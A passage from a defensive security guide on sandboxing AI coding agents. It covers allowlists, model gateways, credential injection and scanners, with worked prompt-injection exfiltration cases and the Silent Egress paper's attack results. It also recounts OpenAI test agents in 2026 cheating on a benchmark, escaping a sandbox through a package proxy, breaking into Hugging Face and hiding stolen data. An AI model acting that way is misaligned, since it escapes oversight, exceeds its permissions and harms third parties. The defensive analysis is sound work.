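| One message limited by Acme's collector | 200 bytes | 288 KB | 174 days |

The first two rows differ only in what the proxy counts. Datadog lets a customer put up to 1,000 logs in one request, so a limit on requests permits five times as much data as a limit on logs. Honeycomb's row also depends on Acme's own limit on fields. Honeycomb caps a text field at 64 KB but permits up to 2,000 fields in an event, with a total just under 1 MB. Without Acme's limit, an event could hold about as much as a Datadog log.

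A limit of one event a minute hardly protects the source code if each event can be as large as the provider allows, because an agent could send all the code in about an hour. Only the 200-byte cap makes bulk copying impractical.

Neither limit protects a credential. A classic GitHub token is 40 characters long, so it fits in one event for every row of the table, and a hostile program can send it in the first minute. An alert on unusual volume wouldn't go off, because one short event is normal. By the time anyone investigates, the attacker may already have used the token.

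Restricting the message to known error codes limits how much data it can carry. A choice among 64 codes carries six bits, so a program would need dozens of events to send a token. At one event a minute, that takes over half an hour, and every event goes to Acme's own project.

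## Model APIs and package proxies that must stay reachable

Acme can do without telemetry, but its agent needs a model to run and packages to build anything. Its allowlist must therefore keep a model API (api.anthropic.com if the agent is Claude Code) and a package proxy. The proxy is an internal mirror that downloads a package from the public registry the first time a build requests it and keeps a copy. Researchers have taken data out through a model API, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of a sandbox through a package proxy.

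### Uploads under a stranger's key

Claude can analyse a document by writing code and running it in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In October 2025 the sandbox's default network setting was "Package managers only", and the first host on its allowlist was api.anthropic.com. That host also serves Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for any customer with an API key. *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, showed that code in the sandbox could upload files to someone else's account with that account's key.

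In his test, a user asked Claude to summarise a document in which Rehberger had planted instructions. Claude saved part of the user's chat history to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. One upload could hold 30 MB, so two could carry Acme's 50 MB of compressed source code. Claude refused some versions of the instructions because an API key in a document looked suspicious, but Rehberger found a wording that worked. A malicious dependency wouldn't have to persuade the model.

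In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the same flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier as a research preview. In a test with Claude Haiku, the agent uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account without needing anyone's approval. In a second test, with the larger Opus 4.5, it uploaded customer records.

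This is a wrong-account failure, like publishing to npm with an attacker's token. But Anthropic ran both the sandbox and the API, so it could have checked that the key belonged to the signed-in customer. Rehberger proposed this fix, so that the sandbox could communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and blamed a process error. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties. The documentation advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly, but an upload can finish before anyone reacts.

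In January, PromptArmor still described the flaw as acknowledged but not fixed. Two days later, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. The change would reduce what the agent can leak, but it isn't the account check Rehberger asked for. Before relying on any Anthropic-hosted sandbox, Acme should sign in with one of its own accounts and try to upload a harmless file with a key from another.

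If the upload succeeds, Acme can switch off network access or allow only specific domains, as Rehberger suggests. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that network access was on by default on certain plans, so Acme may have it enabled without having chosen to.

### Permitting only model requests

Only the program that calls the model needs access to the model API. In Rehberger's test, Claude ran outside the sandbox, so most code inside the sandbox had no reason to contact api.anthropic.com. The same applies to shell commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, so Acme could leave the API off that sandbox's allowlist and the agent would still work.

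Acme's sandbox contains the whole agent, so the entry has to stay. A path rule can still separate inference, which means getting a response from the model, from the other services on the same host:

| Request | Path on api.anthropic.com | Acme's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Get a response from the model | POST `/v1/messages` | Permit |
| Measure the length of a request | POST `/v1/messages/count_tokens` | Permit |
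| Submit a batch of requests for later | `/v1/messages/batches` | Refuse |
| Store or retrieve a file | `/v1/files` | Refuse |
| Anything else | Any other path | Refuse |

The batch path begins with `/v1/messages`, so a rule that allows that prefix followed by a wildcard would also permit batch requests. Anthropic stores batch results for the account to collect later, so someone could also use the batch service to leave data and retrieve it afterward. Acme should list the two permitted paths in full, then check the proxy's log for refused requests that the agent needs.

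This rule blocks the upload that Rehberger and PromptArmor demonstrated, whichever key the request carries. An attacker's key can still expose data on the inference path, because some providers also keep data from ordinary model requests. OpenAI's Responses API, for example, stores responses by default, so if Acme's agent used it with an attacker's key, the attacker could read the responses later.

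A model API can also contact other servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both let callers enable web search or an outside MCP server in a request, and the provider makes the connection. Only the permitted request to the model API passes through Acme's firewall. A path rule can't block these features separately, since they are options in the body of an ordinary model request.

### Putting a gateway in front of the model

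A model gateway handles both problems. It is a server outside the sandbox that passes the agent's requests to the provider, much like the collector that Acme used for error reports:

1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, without a provider key.
2. The gateway refuses any path other than the two in the table, and any request that turns on web access or outside tools.
3. It sets the options that control storage, adds Acme's key and sends the request on.

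The sandbox's allowlist then contains the gateway's address instead of api.anthropic.com. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting can send its model requests to the gateway. As with the collector, a stranger's key has no effect, and Acme's own key stays out of the sandbox.

The gateway should still require proof that a request comes from an Acme sandbox. A separate short-lived key for each sandbox provides this and lets Acme cut off one agent without stopping the others. The gateway should also accept connections only from Acme's sandboxes, so an outsider who steals a key would still need a way to reach the gateway.

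A gateway can't restrict request content as tightly as the collector could, because a coding agent has to send the model long passages of source code. Acme therefore still has to trust its provider with the code. The gateway only ensures that the code goes to the provider under Acme's account and its terms.

It also adds an internet-connected server that the sandbox can reach. Anyone who takes over that server can use its connection, as OpenAI's agents did with a package proxy.

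### How agents got out through OpenAI's package proxy

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the sandboxes got packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted itself. Some other research workloads could also read the web through a cache. The agents used an unreleased research model or GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

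The trouble had started two months earlier, during training:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for each other on the package proxy |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the proxy |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the activity, but they let the test continue |
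| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the proxy offline and restricted how new workloads could use it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again through the proxy, using a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers, and got in by using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

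Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the models, reported access to internal datasets and service credentials but no tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests.

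Writing the first notes didn't require exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same proxy credential, which allowed them to write files there. If Acme splits private and public work between two agents that can both write to the same package proxy, the private agent can pass code to the public one, which can publish it.

#### Public repositories as storage

Once outside, the agents stored what they took in public repositories on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes one agent copying rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another uploaded an encrypted copy of a private 16 MB benchmark archive.

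HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, found two of the public repositories and reports retrieving 510 files from them without logging in. The files included a cloud credential that stayed valid for a few hours after the upload and a database credential with no expiry date. Hugging Face had also sent the repositories' files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers could still get them even if the repositories were deleted.

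This storage route can work without a compromised proxy. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload reached the internet through OpenAI's web cache, which they were allowed to use. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens on the public internet and used them to create a repository. No attacker had to plant these foreign credentials. If Acme permits Hugging Face for model downloads, it should make the rule read-only for the same reason it does so for npm.

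### One service worked and the other didn't

Anthropic's file storage did what its designers intended, but for the wrong account. OpenAI's package proxy did things that nobody intended it to do. A control that fixes one of these problems may have no effect on the other:

| | Anthropic's file storage | OpenAI's package proxy |
|---|---|---|
| How data got out | Through an upload to a stranger's account | Through the proxy's own internet connection |
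| What the sandbox's firewall saw | An allowed connection to api.anthropic.com | Allowed connections to the proxy |
| Where the evidence was | In the request's path and key | In the proxy's outbound connections and administrator accounts |
| Effect of a software update | None, unless the provider adds an account check | Closes known flaws |
| Effect of checking the key | Stops the upload | Doesn't stop someone who controls the proxy |

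A program that takes over a permitted service, such as the package proxy, can also reach everything that the service can reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that the usual allowlist review overlooks these connections, because it asks what data could leave through each host. By that test, an internal package server looks harmless because Acme owns it and outsiders have no accounts there.

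At Acme, the package proxy, the model gateway, the log collector and the egress proxy that enforces the allowlist all fit this description. The reviewer should therefore add a column to the allowlist showing where each internal service can connect.

### Hardening the package proxy

OpenAI's case was extreme because its agents were unusually persistent, had cyber safeguards switched off and found flaws that the software's maker didn't know about. OpenAI says that in later tests the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and tools of its products. But an attacker who gets a malicious dependency into Acme's sandbox may need only a published flaw that Acme hasn't patched, so the first job is to install updates. JFrog fixed the flaws in version 7.161 of Artifactory, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the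 release notes for 7.161.15 credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

GitLab recommends four further measures. GitLab makes software for build jobs, but the measures don't depend on its products.

**Acme can block the paths that a build doesn't use.** A build only downloads packages, so it doesn't need the package proxy's administration, configuration or token-renewal paths. A path rule at the sandbox's egress proxy can permit only GET and HEAD requests to the package directories. This will break features that send POST requests, such as npm's security audit, but Acme can run the audit outside the sandbox.

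The rule should list what is allowed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the types of request agents could make, but within three days agents had found another way through. GitLab's article, published before OpenAI's full report, treats the administrator-token flaw as part of the July escape. But OpenAI dates that flaw to June, so blocking its path would not have been enough in July.

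Acme should also turn off package formats it doesn't use. One of the flaws was in the code that handles Ruby packages, and another was in the code that handles container images. A proxy that serves only JavaScript libraries has less code to attack.

**Limiting the proxy's outbound connections** is more valuable than path blocking because it can still work if the proxy has an unknown flaw. GitLab advises letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves. A separate firewall has to enforce the limit, since anyone who gains control of the proxy can change its settings.

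The limit doesn't stop data from going to the wrong account on an allowed host. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's account on an outside artifact-storage service to store stolen credentials and files for their attacks, and a firewall that permitted the service would not have stopped them.

If Acme can tolerate some delay, it can disconnect the proxy from the internet. A separate job, which the sandbox can't reach, downloads approved packages and copies them to the proxy. The agent has to wait for someone to approve each new library, so this suits a stable project better than an experimental one. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

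Package downloads are repetitive, so odd behaviour is easier to spot than it is on github.com. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of an administration path.

The proxy should be as secure as an internet-facing server. Untrusted code can reach it, so being inside Acme's network offers little protection. Each sandbox should have its own read-only credential, and the proxy should hold no passwords for other systems.

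Acme's release builds and its coding agent should also use different package proxies. In July, an agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the replacement, but if Acme's builds and agent shared a cache, a similar change could put hostile code into the product or into a job that holds customer data.

Alerts help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly linked an alert to agents misusing the proxy, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The signs may also have appeared earlier than OpenAI first described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found agents testing Hugging Face's systems from 13 May.

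OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Acme can adopt a simpler rule for its package proxy. The sandbox would stop automatically if it contacts an administration path or if the proxy tries to contact a host outside its list, and a person would decide whether to restart it.

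## Tying requests to the organisation's own accounts

A safe rule for a shared host specifies the account as well as the hostname. Acme's log collector and model gateway already work this way, because each one adds Acme's key and ignores any other. For the remaining services, Acme's proxy can add the key to each request or reject keys that Acme didn't issue. Some providers will also reject accounts from outside Acme's organisation if the request specifies this restriction.

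### How credential injection works

With credential injection, the real key stays outside the sandbox and a proxy adds it to requests to approved hosts. The sandbox often holds a placeholder, because many tools won't start without something that looks like a key. Airut's *Sandboxed Claude Code over email and Slack* describes an agent sandbox that uses placeholders with the same format as the real credential.

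Suppose Acme's agent has to update tickets in a project tracker at api.example.com. The table shows what happens to one request with Anthropic's network secrets and with the outbound handlers in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). A handler is a short program the customer writes that receives each web request the sandbox makes.

| Step | Anthropic's network secrets | Cloudflare's outbound handlers |
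|---|---|---|
| 1. Acme stores the key | On the cloud environment, with the hosts that may receive it | Outside the sandbox, with a separate key for each sandbox if Acme wants |
| 2. The agent sends a request | It contains no key | It contains no key |
| 3. The proxy picks it up | After the request leaves the virtual machine, the proxy compares its host with the stored list | A process beside the sandbox decrypts the request and passes it to the handler for that host |
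| 4. The proxy adds the key | In the header that Acme chose | In whichever header the handler's code sets |
| 5. The request goes out | From Anthropic's network | From the handler |

Anthropic's version needs no programming and is available on all its paid plans. But the tracker has to accept connections from the internet, so a server behind Acme's firewall won't work. Cloudflare's version takes more effort but gives Acme more control, because the code that adds the key can also check the path or refuse the request.

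Both designs protect the key, so a credential-stealing worm like Shai-Hulud would find nothing it could use elsewhere. Acme can also replace a key in one place without changing any sandbox.

The list of hosts that receive a key needs the same care as an allowlist. Anthropic and Vercel both accept wildcards in this list, and a wildcard covering names that any customer can register would make the proxy send Acme's key to a stranger's server. Storing a key with Anthropic also allows requests to the listed hosts, whereas in LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* configuring a credential never grants access beyond the organisation's network policy.

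### When the sandbox sends a key of its own

Injection keeps Acme's key out of the sandbox, but Acme's source code is still there, and an attacker who plants their own token can use it to send the code out. When Vercel introduced injection for its sandboxes, it wrote that even if an agent is compromised, "there's nothing to exfiltrate", which is true of the key but not of the code.

Whether injection stops a push to stranger/notes depends on what the proxy does with the attacker's token:

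| What the proxy does | What GitHub receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds Acme's token only when the request has none | The attacker's token | The push succeeds |
| Adds Acme's token in a different header | Both tokens | Depends on which header GitHub reads |
| Replaces the attacker's token with Acme's | Acme's token | GitHub refuses, because Acme can't write to stranger/notes |
| Refuses the request | Nothing | The push fails at the proxy |

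So injection prevents the sandbox from using the attacker's account only if the proxy also removes or replaces any credential the sandbox sent. Vercel's proxy overwrites any header that has the same name as an injected one, which Vercel describes as a way to stop the sandbox from substituting its own credentials. The feature is available on the Pro and Enterprise plans.

Cloudflare leaves it to whoever writes the handler to tie requests to the organisation's own account. The sample in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) copies the sandbox's request to github.com, sets an `x-auth-token` header and forwards the rest. Git sends its credential in the `Authorization` header, so an attacker's token there would pass through unchanged. The handler can prevent this by deleting or overwriting `Authorization`, but a developer who pasted the sample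 would have no reason to think this step was missing.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether a network secret replaces a key already in the request, so Acme should test this with two of its own accounts. Network secrets also never apply to api.anthropic.com or to public package registries such as npm and PyPI, so they give no protection on those hosts, where a key from outside the organisation is useful to an attacker.

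A service may also accept credentials in more than one header. The sandbox in deer's *Network & Auth Proxy* reaches Anthropic's model API with a token in the `Authorization` header. Listen Labs, in *We lied to our Claude Code agent*, puts its key for the same API in `x-api-key`. Its simplified sample code overwrites that header and forwards the others, so a request could carry a second credential alongside the company's key. The safest proxy builds a new set of headers from a short list, as Acme's log collector does, and discards everything else.

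Interception can also be incomplete. According to Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic*, handlers don't receive traffic on ports other than 80 and 443. Cloudflare also leaves HTTPS interception off by default in its Containers product. Acme has to block any connection that the proxy can't read, or the attacker's token will pass through unchecked.

### What hostile code can do with an injected key

A program that can't read Acme's key can still use it for as long as the sandbox runs. If the real credential is a developer's broad GitHub token, the proxy will add it both to pushes to acme/app and to pushes to the developer's public fork. Credential injection makes such a push to the fork slightly easier for an attacker, who no longer has to find the token.

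deer shows how much can remain open. Its proxy limits github.com to the paths git uses, and api.github.com to `/repos/` and `/graphql`, but neither rule names an owner. The scope of the token therefore decides where the agent can write. Acme still needs a limited token and path rules for its own repositories.

The same applies to SSH. Docker's *Credentials* describes a forwarding feature that keeps the private key on the developer's computer, where programs in the sandbox can't copy it. But those programs can still request signatures, so they can connect to any SSH git host that the network policy permits and do whatever the developer's key allows. Forwarding also doesn't stop a program from using an SSH key that an attacker supplied.

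Network secrets apply to every session in an environment, no matter who starts the session, so Acme shouldn't add its tracker's key to an environment that other teams use for unrelated work. It should also delete unwanted secrets before archiving an environment, because running sessions keep them.

For third-party services, OpenAI recommends a broker outside the environment that adds the credentials. One key stays readable inside, but it can only connect an environment to OpenAI. It would be sensible to restrict any key that Acme can't move out of the sandbox just as narrowly.

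### Rejecting foreign credentials

Airut's proxy checks the credential in a request before adding a real key. The sandbox gets a surrogate for each real key, and the proxy swaps it for the real one only on the hosts where that key belongs. If a request contains some other credential, the proxy drops it. Haulos built this check to stop data from reaching attacker-controlled accounts and gives Anthropic's Files API as the example.

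In the push to stranger/notes, the attacker's token doesn't match the surrogate, so the proxy removes it and GitHub rejects the push for lack of a credential. The push also fails if the agent uses a developer's own login that it finds saved on a laptop. The developer may work for Acme, but the login doesn't match the surrogate either.

Acme would do better to refuse the whole request than to drop the credential and forward the rest. Some services accept data from anyone and would store the request even after the proxy had removed its key. A refusal also leaves a record. A foreign token in a sandbox that should hold only one surrogate is a strong sign of an attack.

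Kilo, which makes a coding agent, ties the placeholder to one sandbox. It issues each sandbox a short-lived encrypted token, and its proxy makes three checks before it forwards a request:

- Kilo issued the token, and the token hasn't expired.
- The request is going to a host where that kind of token is allowed.
- The request comes from the sandbox that received the token.

The last check helps when several agents run side by side, because one agent can't pass its access to another by leaving the token somewhere they both can read. For model requests, NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes a router that strips any credential the agent supplies and adds the real one.

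#### Credentials that are hard to compare

A proxy can compare a simple header with the value it expects, but some services make this harder. Git's usual login over HTTPS encodes the username and token together, so the proxy has to decode them first. Clients of Amazon's storage service use the secret key to sign each request instead of sending the key, and a proxy that swapped one string for another would invalidate the signature. Airut's proxy signs these requests again with the real key.

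Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes a way to avoid the problem for Cloudflare's own storage. The sandbox requests a file at a made-up hostname, and the handler fetches it from the customer's bucket, looking only under a prefix that contains the sandbox's ID. The sandbox needs neither a key nor access to Cloudflare's public storage address. The handler's code sets the bucket, so the sandbox can't specify a stranger's bucket.

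Checking the credential doesn't help when Acme's own token can write somewhere public, as Haulos's GraphQL test showed. Since version 0.24.0, Airut has also checked the repository and issue IDs in GraphQL requests and rejected requests that refer to anything outside the permitted repositories. Haulos acknowledges that code written for one service takes work to maintain, and that more code in the proxy means more places for a security bug.

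### Keys outside the headers and writes without keys

Some services accept the key in the URL or the body of a request. A proxy that inspects only headers won't inject the organisation's key there or detect a key from someone else's account.

Products differ in which parts of a request they cover. BoxLite's *Secrets and security* describes a proxy that replaces placeholders in the headers, the query string (the part of a URL after a question mark) and the body, but not in the URL path. A placeholder in the path reaches the service unchanged, which rules out injection for chat webhooks whose secret is part of the path. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes "custom secrets" for keys sent in the body, a feature Docker still calls experimental.

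If the proxy replaces placeholders anywhere in a request body, an agent that includes one in a public comment could cause the proxy to publish the real key. This could happen without an attacker, since an agent might paste its environment variables into a bug report. Acme should permit body replacement only on paths where the service expects a key, and never on a host where the agent can post text that others read.

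The proxy has to check for outsiders' credentials everywhere a service accepts them. Amazon's storage service, for example, accepts signed links, which carry their permission in the query string. An attacker can create one in advance for their own bucket, and an upload through it needs no credential in a header. For each permitted host, Acme should look up every place the service accepts a credential, allow only one, and have the proxy refuse requests that use any other.

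Credential checks don't work on services that accept anonymous writes, such as an open Google Form or a paste site. The request has no key to compare, and adding Acme's key doesn't stop the data from reaching someone else's form. Acme has to restrict the destination with an exact hostname or a path rule, or leave the host off the allowlist.

### GitHub's enterprise header

Provider-side restrictions move the check to the service, which has a record of who owns each account. GitHub's version became generally available in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025). The customer's proxy adds a `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` header containing the customer's enterprise ID. When a request includes this header, GitHub refuses any user, or any token tied to a user, from outside that enterprise.

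GitHub would therefore reject a push to stranger/notes made with the attacker's token. Because GitHub checks the account, the header also works on GraphQL, where path rules fail. GitHub also records the refusal in Acme's audit log. The entry doesn't name the account, but it can include an IP address, which Acme can match against its proxy's log.

The feature is available only to companies on GitHub Enterprise Cloud that use Enterprise Managed Users, a system in which the company creates and controls its employees' GitHub accounts. Acme can't use it if its developers have ordinary GitHub accounts. An owner has to switch the feature on, and all traffic must go through a proxy that decrypts requests and adds headers.

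| Traffic | What GitHub does when the header is in use | What Acme still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Git over HTTPS with an outsider's token | Refuses it | Nothing |
| REST or GraphQL with an outsider's token | Refuses it | Nothing |
| Writes outside the enterprise with an app's installation token | Refuses them | Nothing |
| Reads outside the enterprise with an app's installation token | Allows them | Add a path rule if they matter |
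| Anonymous reads of public repositories | Allows them | Add a path rule if they matter |
| Git over SSH | Can't apply the header | Block port 22 on github.com, and block ssh.github.com |
| Build jobs on GitHub's machines | Applies it only if Acme routes them through its proxy | Set up private networking or a separate allowlist |

An installation token belongs to an app rather than a user. Haulos's agent used one to open the unwanted issue, so the third row matters if Acme's agent works the same way. But the public repository in his case belonged to his own organisation, so the header wouldn't have blocked a write there.

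The proxy must overwrite any copy of the header that the sandbox has already sent, because hostile code could otherwise name an enterprise the attacker controls. If the proxy adds a second copy by mistake, the failure is safe because GitHub rejects the request as a configuration error.

GitHub doesn't let managed users publish public repositories, so Acme's public library, acme/sdk, would have to be hosted outside the managed enterprise, and the agent working on it couldn't use a proxy that adds the header. GitHub suggests a separate network without the header for people who contribute to open source. Acme could likewise put its two agents on separate networks, and the agent that works on private code should have no route to the network without the header.

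GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) raised the header's limit to 20 enterprise IDs, which helps a company that has bought another, though GitHub's troubleshooting table still lists more than one ID as an error. For new customers, the announcement recommends GitHub's data-residency product as a simpler option. It gives each enterprise its own subdomain of ghe.com, so a hostname rule can separate Acme's repositories from everyone else's. Acme would also have to remove github.com from the allowlist, or the attacker's repository would still be reachable.

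### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

The large cloud companies have similar controls, but they check different things:

| Control | What the provider checks | What the customer needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tenant restrictions | At sign-in, whether the account belongs to an organisation named in a header | A decrypting proxy and a paid licence for Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service | Azure storage keys and signed links, which involve no sign-in |
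| Google Workspace's allowed-domains header | Whether a signed-in account belongs to a listed domain | A decrypting proxy and a Workspace domain | Anything that needs no sign-in, such as an open form |
| Google Cloud's organisation restrictions | Whether the resource belongs to a listed organisation | A decrypting proxy and a Google Cloud organisation | Google services that don't support the header |
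| Amazon's endpoint policies | Whether the caller and the resource belong to the customer's organisation | A private network at Amazon and an AWS Organizations account | Traffic that reaches Amazon by any other route |

A check at sign-in can stop an employee who tries to use a personal account at work. It is weaker against a hijacked agent, which may never sign in because the attacker has already signed in elsewhere and given it the resulting token. Microsoft's newer version of tenant restrictions can also check tokens when they arrive at some of its services. Acme should confirm which services those are before relying on this check.

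The two controls that check who owns the resource fit this problem better. Google Cloud can refuse an upload to another organisation's bucket, no matter whose token the request carries. Amazon lets the customer require that both the key and the bucket belong to its own organisation.

Amazon's policy is attached to an endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network at Amazon and a service such as S3. Amazon enforces the policy, so Acme doesn't have to decrypt traffic. But the default policy allows everything, and a sandbox on a developer's laptop never uses the endpoint. A sandbox inside Acme's Amazon network can also bypass the policy if it has another route to S3 over the internet. Acme will need a few read-only exceptions, because some software downloads come from buckets that Amazon owns.

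The header-based controls all need a proxy that Acme runs. In Anthropic-hosted cloud environments, outbound traffic goes through Anthropic's proxies, so Acme has nowhere to add GitHub's header. Anthropic also offers self-hosted environments, where traffic leaves through the customer's own network, so these controls can work there.

Anthropic offers companies on its Enterprise plan a comparable header that limits which organisations' accounts can use Claude from the company's network. Before relying on it for the model API, Acme should check that it blocks requests to api.anthropic.com that use an API key from a second account.

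| Service | Credential injection | Rejecting foreign credentials | Provider-side restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git host (GitHub) | Works over HTTPS, with a limited token and a proxy that replaces the sandbox's own | Works over HTTPS, but Acme's own token may still post in public | Enterprise header or a ghe.com subdomain; none for ordinary accounts |
| Cloud storage | Works if the proxy can sign requests again or fetch the files itself | Has to cover signed links as well as headers | Amazon and Google Cloud can check who owns the bucket; Microsoft's check at sign-in misses storage keys |
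| Logging | Works through a collector outside the sandbox | Works if the proxy knows where the provider accepts its key | Sentry has a hostname for each customer; Datadog and Honeycomb have none on their shared log hosts |
| Model API | Works through a gateway, but not through Anthropic's network secrets for api.anthropic.com | Works if the proxy checks every header the API accepts | Depends on the provider and plan |

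## Inspecting content and monitoring permitted traffic

A proxy that decrypts a request to check which account it is going to can also read the data inside. Inspecting the data helps catch material that shouldn't be sent even to the right account, such as a password in a commit to Acme's public library. It works poorly against deliberate theft, because a hostile program can disguise the data before sending it.

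### What scanners match

A secret scanner searches text for credentials. Many providers issue keys in a distinctive format, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters, so the scanner can have a pattern for each provider's keys. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular providers' keys and ten generic patterns for items such as private keys. Passwords have no fixed format, so GitHub uses an AI model to find them.

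Data-loss prevention (DLP) products look for a wider range of sensitive data, often at a company's web proxy. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes patterns that combine a main element with supporting elements close to it. For example, a 16-digit number is more likely to be a payment card number if the word "expires" appears beside it.

Cloudflare's *Configure detection entries* and its changelog, Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention*, cover the main kinds of rule:

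| Rule | What it matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Text in a known format, such as an access key | Keys with no distinctive format |
| Exact data match | Values the company uploaded in advance, such as account numbers | Values missing from the upload |
| Word list | Chosen terms, such as a project's internal name | Text about the project that doesn't use the terms |
| Document fingerprint | Text similar to an example document | Documents unlike any example |
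| Source code detection | Whole source files | Code inside another kind of file or message |

Cloudflare narrowed the last rule in July 2026 because scanning parts of files had caused too many false alarms. An agent that pasted a function from acme/app into an error report would therefore not trigger the rule.

All of these rules require someone to know in advance what the sensitive data looks like. If Acme issues its own internal access keys, no scanner will recognise them until Acme writes a pattern. GitGuardian, which sells a competitor to GitHub's scanner, claims that such generic secrets now make up most leaked credentials.

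Pattern matching can also miss altered data. A program can encode a key so that it no longer matches the pattern but the receiver can still decode it. Cloudflare's exact matching has the same weakness because it compares hashes, and changing a value changes its hash. A scanner can try to reverse the encodings its developers anticipated, but the sender can choose a different one.

Scanners also miss secrets that nobody has disguised. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' own patterns and placed them in different pieces of ordinary code. Mishra's own scanner found more than 99% of them in ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52% when the credential ended in a particular way. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different flaw that affected most of the credential types it detects.

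### Where to put the scanner

GitHub's push protection scans pushes and can refuse them, but Acme can't rely on it when the push goes to stranger/notes. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, the receiving repository's administrators decide whether to use one version. Another version applies to the account that pushes, and GitHub's *Managing push protection for users* shows where the account holder can turn it off. When a push uses a foreign credential, the attacker controls both the repository and the account.

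Push protection is more useful against accidents. It is on by default for new public repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024). If an agent creates such a repository in a developer's account and pushes a recognisable key, GitHub will probably block the push. It wouldn't block source code or the screenshots that Glow found. Push protection also covers only the most identifiable patterns and can fail to scan a very large push in time (GitHub, *Secret scanning detection scope*).

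Acme therefore needs its own scanner outside the sandbox. At the egress proxy, the scanner must unpack git's compressed files before inspecting them. Cloudflare's *Block files that are password-protected, compressed, or otherwise unscannable* (2025) describes a setting that blocks files its scanner can't read. Acme should try that setting on a test repository first, because it might block every push if the scanner can't unpack git's format.

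### Silent Egress: one small model and simple attacks

Two 2026 papers compare content checks with destination checks. In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues studied agents that automatically load a preview of any web address a user mentions. They put a fake API key in the agent's context, asked it to summarise a page, and planted instructions in the page's title, description, body or links telling the agent to send the key to an outside server.

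The agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. It made at least one request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It did so in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions called for a single request, and in 185 of 240 when they called for sending the key in several parts. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a person who read only the agent's replies would miss it. A log of outgoing requests would record it.

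Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words in the address | 0% |
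| Filter for random-looking values | 0% |

The last three zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The address filter blocked words such as "collect", which appeared in the address the sample attacks used. The filter for random-looking values had nothing to block, because the agent made no attempts in those 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values while the filter was active, but don't explain how information about the filter could have reached the model.

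The paper acknowledges that its setup also favoured the attacker, since the key was in plain view and the agent had few instructions of its own. Acme shouldn't expect an 88% success rate against a current coding agent. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a firewall blocks a request the same way whichever model made it.

### The Framing Gap: disguised requests and disguised data

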